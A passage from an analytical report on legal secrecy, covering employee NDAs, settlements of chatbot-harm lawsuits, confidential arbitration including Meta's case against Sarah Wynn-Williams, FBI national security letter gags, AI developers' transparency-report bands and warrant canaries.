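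The true figure could well be higher. Some workers will not have heard of the new laws, and others will have kept obeying their contracts anyway. Employers may also have started to behave better, leaving less to report. In an early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (2026), deHaan, Wang and colleagues found that workplace safety and other conditions improved after states limited NDAs, and that firms filled vacancies faster. But publicity about a new law might prompt people to write about harassment that no contract had stopped them from reporting, which would make the estimate too high.

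News coverage changed in the same direction. In *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025) found that firms affected by such laws received significantly more coverage than unaffected firms, mainly about legal issues and social responsibility, and that this coverage became more negative. Share prices also reacted more strongly to these articles, apparently because they gave investors new information. The effect was concentrated among companies with large workforces and high media visibility, where reporters presumably have more potential sources and more reason to look for them.

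Both studies cover employee NDAs in general, so they do not isolate the effect of settlements, let alone of clauses that forbid disclosing a settlement's existence. They also depend on large samples. OpenAI released many former employees from non-disparagement terms in May 2024, so a researcher could compare their public criticism before and after. But the group numbered only a few hundred, some still had a duty of confidentiality, and all of them had new things to comment on because of that month's news.

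### Lawsuits over harm from chatbots

Families have sued Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, over harm to children. In these cases, unlike in Perkins's, the accusation becomes public before anyone can negotiate to keep it secret. Anyone can look up the court records and read what the family alleges the chatbot wrote, how the companies answer and what the judge decides before trial.

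A settlement stops that flow of information. In an American federal court, the two sides can usually end a case by filing a short signed notice, without filing the contract or giving a reason. The docket shows that the case is over, but it may not show what the company paid, whether it promised to change the product, or whether the parents may still criticise it. A bare dismissal does not prove that there was a settlement, since the family might have run out of money or lost confidence in its claim. A child's settlement often needs a judge's approval, which can put more on the record, although courts may seal the figures.

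The largest loss may be the evidence that neither side had yet filed in court. Before a trial, each side can demand the other's internal documents, and a court order often keeps them confidential while the case continues. A trial would make many of them public. If the case settles first, the family's lawyers may have read what the company knew about the risks but be unable to repeat it. An outsider can see from the docket that the two sides were exchanging documents, but not what was in them.

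Most of the statutes above would not help, because they protect workers or people who complain of harassment and discrimination. The Sunshine in Litigation Act fits better. It applies in Florida, where Megan Garcia sued both companies in 2024 after her son's death, and it voids any part of a contract that has the purpose or effect of concealing a public hazard, which includes a product that has caused injury and is likely to cause more. A parent bound by a secret settlement could argue that the chatbot is such a product. The company would probably reply that it has since added safeguards, so further injury is no longer likely. A court would need recent evidence about the product to decide.

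Without such a law, the parent would have to rely on the public policy defence. A danger to other children would weigh heavily against enforcement, but the company could point out that her original complaint is still public and already warns of the danger. That argument is much weaker for facts she learned only from the company's internal documents.

A company can also pay a family before the family sues. That leaves no court docket to search, so a researcher who counts lawsuits to estimate how often chatbots harm people will miss the case.

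## Confidential arbitration

Arbitration can keep a dispute off the public docket even when the two sides fight it to the end. They hire a private arbitrator, often a lawyer or a retired judge, to decide the case instead of a court, usually because one of them put an arbitration clause in a contract long before the dispute. One side files a demand with a provider such as the American Arbitration Association (AAA), both sides present evidence, and the arbitrator issues a decision called an award. The papers stay in private files. A court normally gets involved only if someone resists, for example when the loser refuses to pay or asks a judge to set the award aside.

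Many employees have no alternative to arbitration. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *The growing use of mandatory arbitration* (2017), more than 60 million American workers had signed agreements that barred them from taking claims such as discrimination to court.

### What a party may still say

People who attend a private arbitration hearing are not automatically barred from discussing it. The law firm Fish & Richardson warns that most of its clients assume arbitration is confidential, although nothing in the AAA's rules absolutely requires this. The rules for large cases require the arbitrator to keep hearings private, so a reporter cannot attend, but an employee who was there could still describe the hearing to one afterwards.

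A company that wants to prevent this needs a separate clause, and the AAA offers a sample in its guide to drafting contracts. The sample bars the parties and the arbitrator from revealing the existence, content or results of an arbitration without both sides' written consent, unless the law requires disclosure. It is an existence gag that covers the arbitration but not the contract itself.

| Statement by an employee | Does the sample clause allow it? |
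|---|---|
| "My contract sends disputes to confidential arbitration." | Yes |
| "I have never brought a case against my employer." | Yes, if it is true |
| "My manager passed me over because I was pregnant." | Probably, if she does not mention the case |
| "I have brought a case and can't discuss it." | No |
| "I won." | No |

An employee can therefore warn people about the clause before she has a dispute, and anyone who has not filed a case can say that they haven't. But once she files a case, she cannot tell a colleague with the same manager that she filed it or that she won.

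### Meta's case against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Sarah Wynn-Williams worked at Facebook from 2011 to 2017 and became its director of global public policy. Facebook's parent company, Meta, now also develops AI. After Facebook fired her, she signed a severance agreement and accepted $780,000, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. She has since argued that she had no reasonable alternative because she needed health coverage for herself and her two young children.

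In *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the former employee's lawyers at Selendy Gay describe her 2017 severance agreement with Meta. She promised not to make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company and to arbitrate disputes, and Meta promised not to disparage her. Wilkins (2026), in *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*, writes that she made the non-disparagement promise when she joined, but she made it in the severance agreement. The difference helps Meta because it can point to the money she received in return.

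In March 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams was about to publish *Careless People*, a memoir that accused executives of sexual harassment and described Mark Zuckerberg's efforts to win favour with Chinese officials. On 6 March Meta wrote to her publisher, Macmillan, threatening to sue for defamation. The next day it instead filed an emergency demand for arbitration under her severance agreement and asked the arbitrator to stop publication.

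The change of approach made Meta's task much easier. In a defamation case, Meta would have had to address whether the book was true, and American courts very rarely stop a publication before deciding that. In the arbitration, it only had to show that she had probably broken a promise not to criticise the company. The emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, ruled for Meta on 12 March, the day after the book came out. The Washington Times (2025) reported that his order forbade her to make disparaging comments, whether or not she thought they were true. The order also required her to stop promoting the book, retract earlier comments and halt distribution as far as she could.

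The order barred Sarah Wynn-Williams from promoting *Careless People*, but she had little control over its distribution, so the book stayed on sale and became a bestseller. She had not attended the arbitration hearing, and her lawyers say Meta sent the notice to an old email address that it knew she no longer used. Macmillan, her publisher, attended and argued that the arbitration agreement did not bind it, according to Insurance Journal (2025). An arbitrator's power comes from the parties' contract, and Macmillan had signed no contract with Meta. Macmillan told Fortune (2025) that the order had no impact on it and did not refer to the claims in the book.

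On 31 March, Gowen refused to withdraw the order. According to her lawyers, he suggested that she could not even talk informally with legislators, because they might repeat her allegations in public. She nevertheless testified before a Senate subcommittee nine days later.

A second arbitrator took over in May 2025 to decide the whole case. In March 2026 Meta asked him to penalise Wynn-Williams for several public appearances, at $1,500 for each alleged violation. It is also claiming $50,000 for each breach of the severance agreement. Her lawyers say she avoided mentioning Meta or the book at these events. In April the arbitrator warned that she would break the order if she chose to appear anywhere she should know the book would be on sale and her presence would probably help sell it. She sat silently on stage during a panel at the Hay Festival, a literary festival in Wales. Meta asked for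 further penalties, citing press reports that the publicity had increased sales.

Meta calls the book a mixture of old claims and "false accusations about our executives" in a statement carried by the NZ Herald, and says it fired Sarah Wynn-Williams for poor performance. The company told a federal court in August 2026 that she had agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted the $780,000. It also describes her lawsuit as a ploy to sell more copies, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026).

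Fortune (2026) reported that she had filed that lawsuit in California in June, claiming that she signed the severance agreement under duress. Her lawyers also argue that an arbitrator may grant only remedies that a court could grant, and that no court could ban speech before finding it unlawful. Meta can answer that people may give up some of their freedom of speech by contract. Her objection that the order is too broad is harder to answer, because the severance agreement let her express good-faith opinions in her later work if they were not disparaging, and her lawyers say the order left out that protection.

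They also rely on Meta's public statements. In 2018 the company announced that it would stop forcing employees to arbitrate sexual harassment claims, and in 2022 it told shareholders that it did not enforce non-disparagement terms that prevent discussion of unlawful conduct at work. These assurances might protect what she wrote about harassment but would not obviously cover her chapters on China.

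The arbitrator had scheduled the full hearing for October. The interim order still bound her when she gave the Orwell Lecture in London on 26 November, according to Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole*. By then, an emergency order made after a hearing she did not attend had restricted her for more than 20 months.

### Why this case became public

Meta itself published the order, and its communications director posted a link to it on the day of the ruling. The Edge Malaysia's *Meta wins halt to promotion of 'Careless People' tell-all book* (2025) relied on Meta's copy. The publicity helped Meta because readers learned that an arbitrator had sided with the company, and event organisers learned that inviting the book's author could cause trouble.

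Under the AAA's sample clause, Meta would have needed the author's consent to post the order, and she would have needed Meta's consent to explain her silence. The audience at Hay knew the reason and gave her a standing ovation. Had the case been secret, they would have seen an author stay silent for no apparent reason, and most festivals would have received only a polite refusal.

Few arbitrations give anyone this much reason to publicise them. An employee who claims unpaid wages usually has no publisher to speak for her, and her employer gains nothing by announcing the case. If she wins and the employer pays, neither side needs a court to enforce the award. Wynn-Williams created a public docket by suing Meta in federal court, but she needed lawyers and money to do it and had to risk a large claim for damages.

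### Unfair process and unfair terms

An employee who wants a public hearing can argue that the arbitration agreement is unconscionable, meaning too unfair for a court to enforce. Procedural unconscionability concerns how the parties made the contract, for example whether the employer hid a term or gave the employee no chance to negotiate. Substantive unconscionability concerns terms that are too harsh or one-sided. California courts require some of both, but more of one can make up for less of the other.

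A secrecy clause can favor the company even when it binds both sides in the same words. If a telephone company arbitrates the same charge 200 times, it sees all 200 results and learns which arguments work, while each customer sees only one. The federal appeals court for the western states made this point in *Ting v. AT&T* (2003), about a contract for millions of Californian customers that prohibited either side from disclosing the existence, content or results of an arbitration. The court held that the secrecy term was unconscionable and noted that secrecy could also keep people from finding evidence of deliberate misconduct.

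In *Ramos v. Superior Court* (2018), a California appeals court extended this concern to employment. Constance Ramos, a partner at a law firm, had accused the firm of discrimination. Her agreement required strict confidence about all aspects of the arbitration, and the court thought this would make it harder for her to approach witnesses informally. The agreement had other unfair terms, including one that made her share the cost of the arbitrators. The court refused to enforce any of it, so she could take her claim to a public court.

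The federal court that had decided *Ting* reached the opposite result in *Kilgore v. KeyBank* (2013), where students of a failed helicopter school had sued the bank that financed their tuition. It sent them to arbitration, reasoning that the enforceability of the secrecy clause was a separate question, which they could raise with the arbitrator. This addresses the clause's effect on the students but not on outsiders, who, as with OpenAI's exit agreements, may never hear of a private ruling.

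The three cases fit the pattern that Resnik, Garlock and Wang found in their study of efforts to silence people in arbitration. Some judges have refused to enforce secrecy duties, but many have accepted them despite the advantage they give to companies that arbitrate repeatedly, so an employee cannot safely assume that a court will let her speak. People who signed OpenAI's exit agreement could cite the deadline and the threat to their equity as strong evidence of an unfair process, but they would still have to show that the arbitration terms themselves were unfair.

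### How federal law limits the states

States cannot simply ban secret arbitration. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes agreements to arbitrate enforceable, except on grounds that would defeat any contract, such as fraud, duress or unconscionability. The Act overrides conflicting state rules, a result lawyers call preemption.

The Supreme Court applied this strictly in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). California's courts had treated many consumer contracts that banned class actions as unconscionable. Although that rule formally applied to contracts of every kind, the Court held that the Act overrode it because it interfered with basic features of arbitration, such as informality.

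*Concepcion* therefore weakened *Ting*, because a company can argue that privacy, like informality, is a basic feature of arbitration. But it did not end challenges to confidentiality clauses; *Ramos* was decided seven years later. A judge has a stronger basis for objecting to a specific harsh term, such as a ban on contacting witnesses, than for objecting that arbitration is less public than a trial.

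A state law that voided confidentiality only in arbitration agreements would probably fail because it would single out arbitration. A law that voided any contract term concealing harassment, including terms in settlements and employment contracts, would have a better chance. The public policy defence that might have helped Zelda Perkins also applies to contracts in general, though a judge may let the arbitrator decide it.

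Congress limited the Federal Arbitration Act in 2022 with the Ending Forced Arbitration of Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment Act. A person who alleges sexual assault or harassment can now refuse to arbitrate, even if she agreed to do so before the dispute arose. A court decides whether the law covers her case. She may still choose arbitration if she prefers privacy. The law lets her file a public complaint before any settlement, but it does not void a promise to stay silent.

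It is less clear whether the law helps Wynn-Williams. It applies only to disputes or claims that arose after its enactment, and only to arbitration agreements made before the dispute. She says the harassment happened before she signed the severance agreement in 2017, so Meta could argue that the dispute predates both the agreement and the law. Her lawyers reply that the present dispute is about what she disclosed about the harassment, so it arose eight years after the agreement and after the law took effect. Meta could also argue that it is enforcing a promise about speech, not answering a harassment claim. The law would help her only if a court accepted her description of the dispute on both points.

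Other workplace claims still go to arbitration. *Meta's Motion To Compel Arbitration Granted In Civil Rights Act 'Retaliation' Suit* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that in 2025 a New York judge sent a former Meta employee's suit to arbitration because it did not allege sexual harassment, though the employee had complained about the treatment of women at the company. Former Meta employees also claim that the company used AI to select disproportionate numbers of disabled workers for layoffs. *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026) reports that a judge thought these claims were probably better suited to arbitration too. The public might then never see the evidence about how the software chose people. The 2022 law would not cover a warning about AI safety either, a gap that some bills on AI whistleblowers aim to close.

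### Asking the provider

In California, outsiders can learn of confidential consumer arbitrations without the parties disclosing them. Section 1281.96 of the state's Code of Civil Procedure requires arbitration providers to publish data on these cases, which include many employment disputes. For each case, the provider must name the company but not the individual, and report details such as the type of dispute, the outcome, any sum awarded and the arbitrator.

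A company's secrecy clause cannot prevent disclosure that the law requires of the arbitration provider, and the AAA's sample clause makes an exception for such disclosure. As with asking a city for a mayor's NDA, outsiders can get the information without the person under the restriction having to say anything. A job applicant can look up an employer and count the discrimination cases against it, even if everyone involved has promised neither to confirm nor deny them.

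The entries contain much less than a court file. A reader might learn that an employee lost a discrimination claim in 2025, but not what she alleged, which manager she accused or what the company's internal emails showed. A company's absence from one provider's data is weak evidence that it has had no cases, because its contracts may name a different provider. If the parties hire an arbitrator directly, providers may have nothing to publish. The law focuses on arbitration terms that a company required someone to accept, so it might not cover a severance agreement that a senior employee negotiated individually.

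Resnik and colleagues concluded from the American Arbitration Association's published records that virtually none of the millions of people using the covered services and products file individual arbitration claims. Customers may be content, or they may find that a claim over a small charge is not worth the trouble, but the records alone don't show which.

### Estimating the claims that nobody files

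Estlund (2018), in *The Black Hole of Mandatory Arbitration*, tried to separate satisfied workers from those who had a claim but never filed it. She compared employees who must arbitrate with employees who can still go to court, using the second group to estimate how many claims the first would otherwise have brought.

Let B be the number of workers who have to arbitrate, F the number who are free to sue, and C the number of claims that the free workers file in court. If both groups have equally many grievances, then

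expected claims = B × C / F

missing claims = expected claims − claims filed in arbitration

If, for example, 60 million workers who are free to sue file 600,000 claims, then 60 million workers bound to arbitrate should also file 600,000. If the arbitration records contain only 6,000 claims, or 1% of the expected number, then 594,000 are missing.

Estlund estimated that employees file under 2% of the claims covered by mandatory arbitration, leaving as many as 722,000 unfiled, according to The Regulatory Review. Together, these figures imply that employees file fewer than about 15,000 claims, which is roughly 2% of the 737,000 filed and unfiled claims combined. Based on the Economic Policy Institute's count of 60 million workers, 722,000 unfiled claims would be about 12 per 1,000 workers.

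The two groups may differ in ways that affect this comparison. For example, employers that require arbitration might have better working conditions, or might settle more complaints before anyone files. But these differences would have to be enormous to explain the result. If bound workers had only a quarter as many claims as Estlund expected, the share they filed would rise from 2% to 8%, and 92% would still be missing. Malin (2018), in *Where Have All the Claims Gone?*, has some quibbles with Estlund's article but finds the case compelling.

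Most of these missing claims were never brought, so they are not secret cases. Estlund writes, in an abstract quoted in Public Citizen's *Mandatory arbitration in employment contracts*, that the disputes "simply evaporate before they are ever filed". A lawyer may turn down a worker whose claim is too small to cover the cost of bringing it, particularly if the contract also bans class actions. Secrecy probably makes this worse, because neither the lawyer nor the worker can learn that someone else won a similar case. A law requiring every award to be published would help them, but it would provide no evidence about claims that nobody brought.

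Estlund's figures also show that an empty record is weak evidence about any one company. Suppose an AI developer has 5,000 employees who must arbitrate, and that her highest estimate applies to them. Similar workers who could sue would take about 60 claims to court, but these employees would file only about one claim in arbitration. By chance, they could easily file none, and an outsider searching both the court dockets and the arbitration provider's data would then find nothing.

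## National security letters

The existence gags in the AAA's sample clause and in Anthropic's old agreements were terms of private contracts. Under a public law, the FBI can impose such a gag without the recipient's consent by sending a national security letter (NSL), a demand for customer records that needs no judge's approval. These letters nearly always forbid the recipient to reveal them, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that has represented recipients in court.

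### What a letter demands and what it hides

Section 2709 of Title 18 of the US Code lets the FBI ask phone and internet companies for a customer's name, address, length of service and call billing records. Other statutes cover bank records and credit reports. According to Google's *US national security requests*, the FBI cannot use a national security letter to get emails, search queries or users' IP addresses. An AI developer might therefore have to identify the person behind an account, but it would not have to hand over that person's chats. To get those, the government would need stronger legal authority, such as a search warrant or a demand under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA).

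In *In re National Security Letter* (2017), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, explains that the FBI's director or a senior official designated by the director, such as the head of a field office, must sign each letter. The signer must certify that the records are relevant to an authorised investigation of international terrorism or spying. An investigation of an American may not be based solely on activities protected by the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech.

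The FBI can add a gag if an official of the same rank certifies that disclosure "may result" in harm to national security, an investigation, diplomatic relations or someone's physical safety. Section 2709(c) then forbids the company and its staff to tell anyone that the FBI "has sought or obtained access to information or records". The gag restricts little besides disclosure of the letter's existence, because the company already had the customer's records and learned mainly that the FBI wanted them.

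The recipient of a national security letter may tell a lawyer about it, as well as anyone whose help it needs to comply and anyone else the FBI approves. It must warn them that the gag binds them too. The FBI can ask for the names of everyone the recipient tells except the lawyer, so the recipient can get legal advice without alerting the government. Zelda Perkins had less freedom, because any new lawyer first had to sign an NDA that satisfied Miramax.

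The customer has the most reason to object to the letter, but she cannot challenge it because she is not on the list of people who may be told about it.

### How a recipient gets a court to review the gag

A recipient can file its own petition in a federal court. Since 2015 it has also had an easier option under section 3511, which lawyers call reciprocal notice:

1. The recipient tells the government that it wants a judge to review the gag. EFF reports that, according to the government, a short letter or a phone call is enough.
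2. Within 30 days, the government must ask a court for an order that keeps the gag in place. A senior official has to certify specific facts showing why disclosure may cause one of the four harms.
3. The judge should rule quickly. If the government asks, she examines its evidence in private, without the recipient's lawyers.
4. If she finds good reason to believe that disclosure may cause one of the harms, she must issue the order, but she can attach conditions such as regular reviews. The gag stays in force until she decides.

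The recipient of a national security letter can get a ruling without breaking the gag or starting a lawsuit, whereas someone who had signed OpenAI's exit agreement would have had to do one or the other.

Reciprocal notice works only if the recipient wants to speak. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, has a policy of invoking it for every letter, and EFF lists Apple, Adobe and Dropbox among companies with similar commitments. A bank that sees no benefit in discussing FBI demands can leave its gags unchallenged. The Ninth Circuit thought the law's validity did not depend on whether some or even most recipients never ask for review. That is reasonable if the gag affects only the recipient's freedom to speak, but the gag also keeps information from customers and voters, who cannot request review.

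Under procedures from November 2015, the FBI must review gags even when nobody complains. It must review each gag three years after the investigation begins and again when the investigation closes, and lift it unless one of the legal grounds for secrecy still applies. In a ten-year investigation, the FBI may therefore go seven years without reviewing the gag. If it keeps the gag when the investigation closes, the procedures require no further review.

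Google publishes national security letters once the FBI lifts their gag orders. Of 20 letters released between May and October 2024, half had been secret for more than three years. The FBI had issued the oldest in April 2011, over 13 years before its release, and the newest only seven months before. These figures probably understate how long gag orders usually last, because the list leaves out every letter that is still secret.

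The FBI can also lift a gag only in part. When it closed the investigation behind a 2011 letter to CREDO Mobile, a phone company, it allowed CREDO to disclose that it had received the letter and whether it had provided information. CREDO still could not reveal anything that might identify the customer. EFF reports that the FBI called this remaining gag permanent, but outsiders now know that the gag is why CREDO will not say more.

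### How the courts came to accept the gag

Recipients have challenged these gags mainly as prior restraints, government orders that forbid speech in advance instead of punishing it afterward. American courts distrust such orders because they can suppress lawful speech before anyone has heard it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required three safeguards: a restraint may last only briefly before a court reviews it, the court must act promptly, and the censor must go to court and prove its case.

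Recipients also invoked strict scrutiny, the test for laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government has to prove that such a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A law fails if a less restrictive one would work at least as well.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, considered an earlier version of the statute in *John Doe, Inc. v. Mukasey* (2008). Under that version, a recipient who wanted to speak had to sue, and the judge had to accept the FBI's certification of harm unless the FBI had acted in bad faith. The court held that the government could constitutionally keep using the gag if it told recipients they could object, went to court promptly when they did, and let the judge decide independently whether secrecy was necessary.

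Susan Illston, a federal judge in California, went further in March 2013. In a case about CREDO's 2011 letter, she ruled that the rules on gags and on court review of them violated the First Amendment. Georgetown Law notes that she also found a violation of the separation of powers between Congress, the president and the courts. She did not think she could save the statute by removing the defective parts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations* (2014), so she barred the FBI from issuing letters under it. But she suspended her order during the appeal, and the letters continued. She also upheld later letters to CREDO and to the internet company Cloudflare, because the FBI had followed the Second Circuit's safeguards.

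In December 2013, advisers appointed by President Obama recommended stricter rules, under which a judge would approve each letter in advance and gags would end within 180 days unless a judge renewed them. FBI Director James Comey objected, The Intercept (2015) reported. The article also listed past abuses, saying that the FBI had issued some letters without proper authority and used "after-the-fact" letters to cover requests that were already illegal.

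The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 still let the FBI send a letter and impose a gag without a judge's approval, but it wrote the Second Circuit's main safeguards into law. It required the government to justify a gag with specific facts and to review gags periodically, and it let gagged companies publish rough counts of the demands they had received.

Illston then found the amended law constitutional. She upheld the gags on three letters but lifted those on CREDO's 2013 letters because the FBI's certification was insufficient. The government appealed that part of her decision but later dropped the appeal, so judicial review has freed at least one recipient from a gag.

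When the case returned to the Ninth Circuit in 2017, the judges agreed that the gag restricts speech based on its content, since it forbids discussing one specific subject. They therefore applied strict scrutiny. Nobody disputed that national security was a compelling interest, so the result depended on whether the law was narrowly tailored. The judges found that it was and upheld the law.

The companies argued that the law silences too much, because a business with millions of customers could reveal that it had received one letter without warning any suspect. The Ninth Circuit answered that in such a case the FBI could not properly certify a risk of harm. EFF replied that the FBI rarely lets large companies report particular letters, so the court was trusting officials to limit their own power. EFF's objection is strong, because the court's answer works only if officials assess each recipient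 carefully, and outsiders cannot check this while the letters and the evidence are secret.

The companies also objected that gags could last forever. The court acknowledged that the FBI's reviews did not fully solve this, but noted that a judge could require the government to keep justifying a gag. One court in Maryland had ordered a review every 180 days until the FBI's procedures took effect. In a later case, the Ninth Circuit held that judges do not have to schedule such reviews, though recipients can request one as often as they like (Berg, 2022, *9th Circ. Says Courts Needn't Initiate Security Letter Reviews*).

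### Did the recipient ever mean to speak?

The Ninth Circuit doubted that *Freedman* applied to these gags because the recipient of a letter, unlike a cinema owner who already wants to show a film before the censor intervenes, "did not intend to speak" until the government contacted it. The court took the quoted phrase from the Second Circuit.

This reasoning is too broad. It would apply to every recipient, because nobody can plan to discuss a letter before knowing that it exists. It is especially weak for companies that regularly publish the number of subpoenas and search warrants they receive, since they would plainly publish the number of national security letters too.

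The court's better argument was that a company learns of the FBI's interest only from the letter, so the gag doesn't stop it from saying anything it could have said before the letter arrived. The Supreme Court has made a similar distinction for grand jury witnesses, holding that a state may not stop a witness from revealing what he knew before he testified, but letting stand a ban on disclosing another witness's testimony. EFF still objects that some recipients of letters can be silenced indefinitely, although witnesses cannot be silenced indefinitely about their own testimony.

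People who signed OpenAI's exit agreement promised not to criticise the company over things they had learned long before, so a similar distinction would have favoured them. But the First Amendment restricts the government rather than private companies, so they could not have used it to challenge the agreement in the same way.

The Ninth Circuit found that the 2015 law provided all three *Freedman* safeguards, so it did not have to settle whether the gag was a true prior restraint. In 2022 it amended its opinion and described the challenge as one to the law's application to these recipients, not to the law as a whole. Justia's *Under Seal v. Jefferson Sessions* (2022) summarises a concurring opinion by Chief Judge Mary Murguia, who wanted to make explicit that the decision assumed the gag was a prior restraint. A future recipient can therefore still argue that the Constitution requires the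 safeguards, which would matter if Congress repealed them.

### Reporting bands and *Twitter v. Garland*

A gagged company may publish the number of national security demands it has received only as a range, or band. A band of 100 covers a whole year and appears later than the wider bands of 250, 500 or 1,000, which can be published twice a year. A company that uses bands of 500 can report NSLs separately from FISA demands.

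The lowest reporting band always starts at zero. CREDO and Cloudflare complained that this forces a company that has received a letter to suggest it may have received none. The Ninth Circuit declined to "quibble" with the ranges Congress chose. But starting at zero has the same effect as an existence gag, because a band of 1 to 99 would reveal that the company had received at least one demand.

Twitter sued the government in 2014 for the right to publish more precise numbers, which the government said were classified. The law firm ZwillGen reports that the trial judge initially found the bands too broad, but the court dismissed the suit in 2020. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the government in *Twitter v. Garland* in March 2023. According to Willamette Law Online (2023), it held that officials had examined Twitter's proposed report individually and had narrowly tailored their restrictions to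 protect national security. It also held that the *Freedman* safeguards did not apply and that Twitter's lawyers had no right to see the classified evidence.

The blog post *Twitter v. Garland* (2023) says law students learn that prior restraints are almost never permissible, yet the court found the one in this case "just fine". EFF criticised the ruling as part of a trend towards "prior restraint lite", which gives the government more control over speech about its own investigations than over journalism.

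The government already publishes exact national totals, so exactness alone does not make a number dangerous. But exact figures for each company, unlike a national total, might help a suspect choose between two email services by suggesting which one the FBI was watching. This concern is most convincing for a small company whose count rises from zero to one, and much weaker for a large company with hundreds of demands, where a suspect could learn almost nothing about his own account from an exact number.

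### The official counts

The FBI issued 8,865 letters in 2025, 18% fewer than the 10,854 in 2024, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). The letters contained 29,203 requests, down from 37,267. A letter that asks one provider about three email addresses counts as three requests.

The Justice Department (2026) gives Congress a different breakdown of the same 29,203 requests:

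| Type of request in 2025 | Requests | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| About Americans | 7,519 | 1,962 |
| About other people | 14,004 | 3,819 |
| For basic subscriber information only | 7,680 | 1,690 |

The number of people may be too high, because the FBI can count someone twice if two letters spell her name differently. The totals also include letters to banks and credit agencies, so they do not show how many went to technology companies, let alone AI developers.

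The FBI issued 30,877 national security letters from 2023 to 2025, but this figure doesn't show how many gags are still in force. If most of the letters came with gags, and those gags last as long as the ones on Google's list, thousands of these letters are probably still secret.

The older figures are needlessly hard to use. *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters* (Bellon, Haller and colleagues, 2024), which collected them, found that the government had repeatedly changed the format and published scanned pages that researchers had to transcribe and check by hand. Some of the numbers were also inconsistent with each other. The paper recommends a standard format, which the government could adopt without giving up any secrecy.

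### What AI developers report

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use different bands, so their figures are hard to compare.

| Company and period | What it counts | Demands | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to December 2025 | NSLs and FISA demands together | 0–249 | 0–249 |
| Anthropic, all of 2024 | NSLs and FISA demands together | 0–99 | 0–99 |
| Google, July to December 2023 | NSLs | 500–999 | 2,000–2,499 |
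| Google, July to December 2023 | FISA demands for content | 0–499 | 118,000–118,499 |

OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* combines NSLs with FISA demands and gives a range of 0 to 249 for both demands and affected accounts in the second half of 2025. This rules out large-scale collection from ChatGPT through such demands, since the service has hundreds of millions of users. But OpenAI may have received none, and if it did receive any, the combined figure doesn't show whether the government asked only for names or for whole conversations.

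A band can also hide a trend. Ordinary requests to OpenAI for non-content information rose from 57 in the second half of 2024 to 224 a year later. OpenAI's summary page, *Trust & transparency*, lists 620 for the first half of 2026 but gives no national security figure for that period. If national security demands had started at 20 and grown at the same rate, they would have reached about 79 and then 218. All three numbers fall in the 0 to 249 band, so readers would have seen no change while the total rose more than tenfold.

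Anthropic's national security figure uses a narrower band but covers an older period. Its *Government Requests Report* for the second half of 2025 lists 20 ordinary requests for non-content data and two for content, while the national security figure covers 2024. Its *Transparency Hub*, updated in July 2026, listed no newer report. In the report for the first half of 2025, Anthropic could give an exact count of ordinary requests, which was zero, but it gave the national security figure for 2024 as 0–99.

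That band is weak evidence that Anthropic has received a demand. The law on bands applies to a company "subject to a nondisclosure requirement", so a company that had never received a secret demand could apparently say so. Warrant canaries are based on this idea. But a cautious company may use the band from the beginning to avoid changing its wording when the first demand arrives.

Google's figures cover all its services, so they do not show how many demands concerned people using its AI models. A band of 500 is very precise for Google's FISA demands for content, since it is less than half a percent of the 118,000 accounts affected. The same band is nearly useless for a company with a handful of letters, because it shows only that the number is below 500. Even AT&T, one of America's largest phone companies, gives only 0–499 letters for the second half of 2025 in its *Transparency Report*.

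Google has also found a lawful way to report a minimum above zero. In October 2016, after the FBI lifted one gag, Google changed its count of letters for the second half of 2015 from 0–499 to 1–499. It has since released more letters from that period, and the range is now 12–499. Each release makes the range for its period slightly more informative, but recent ranges remain vague.

### What private contracts lack

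Readers of OpenAI's report on government demands know from the statute that the company may be under a gag order, and they can see from the reported range the largest number of demands it could be hiding. By contrast, before May 2024, outsiders trying to interpret the silence of OpenAI's former employees had no published rule to guide them and no count of how many had signed secrecy agreements.

An AI developer could publish similar information about its own contracts. It could post its standard exit terms and report, for example, that between 500 and 599 former employees have promised not to disparage it. Outsiders would then have a reasonable value for p in the formula for silent people, without the company having to name anyone.

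Reciprocal notice could work for contracts too. A former employee would tell the company that she wanted to disclose her agreement, and the company would have 30 days to ask a court to stop her or lose its right to object. She could find out whether the clause binds her without risking her equity.

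## Warrant canaries

The gag on a national security letter takes effect only when the letter arrives, so until then a company can truthfully publish a warrant canary, a statement that it has received none. The name refers to the canaries that miners took underground because carbon monoxide made the birds ill before it harmed people. According to Just Security's *Twitter’s First Amendment Suit & the Warrant-Canary Question*, the first warrant canaries were library signs stating that the FBI had not come and that visitors should watch for the sign's removal.

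### How a canary works

Riseup, a collective that provides email and other services to activists, has one of the more carefully designed canaries. Riseup's *Canary Statement* works like this:

1. Riseup states that it controls all its infrastructure and that nobody has forced it to change its system to let outsiders in.
2. It lists the dates on which it will renew the statement: the first of February, May, August and November.
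3. It signs the text with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the text and that nobody has altered it since.
4. It links to a recent news article, which shows that it did not sign a stack of statements in advance.
5. If the statement stops being true, Riseup does not renew it.
6. A reader who finds no renewal on the due date infers that something in the statement may no longer be true.

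The signature shows who made the statement but not whether it is true. Readers also have to decide how late a renewal can be before they worry. The latest signature on Riseup's page is dated the evening of 2 November 2026, a day after it was due. With a stated grace period of, say, a week, readers would know to ignore a delay like that.

### Reddit's missing sentence

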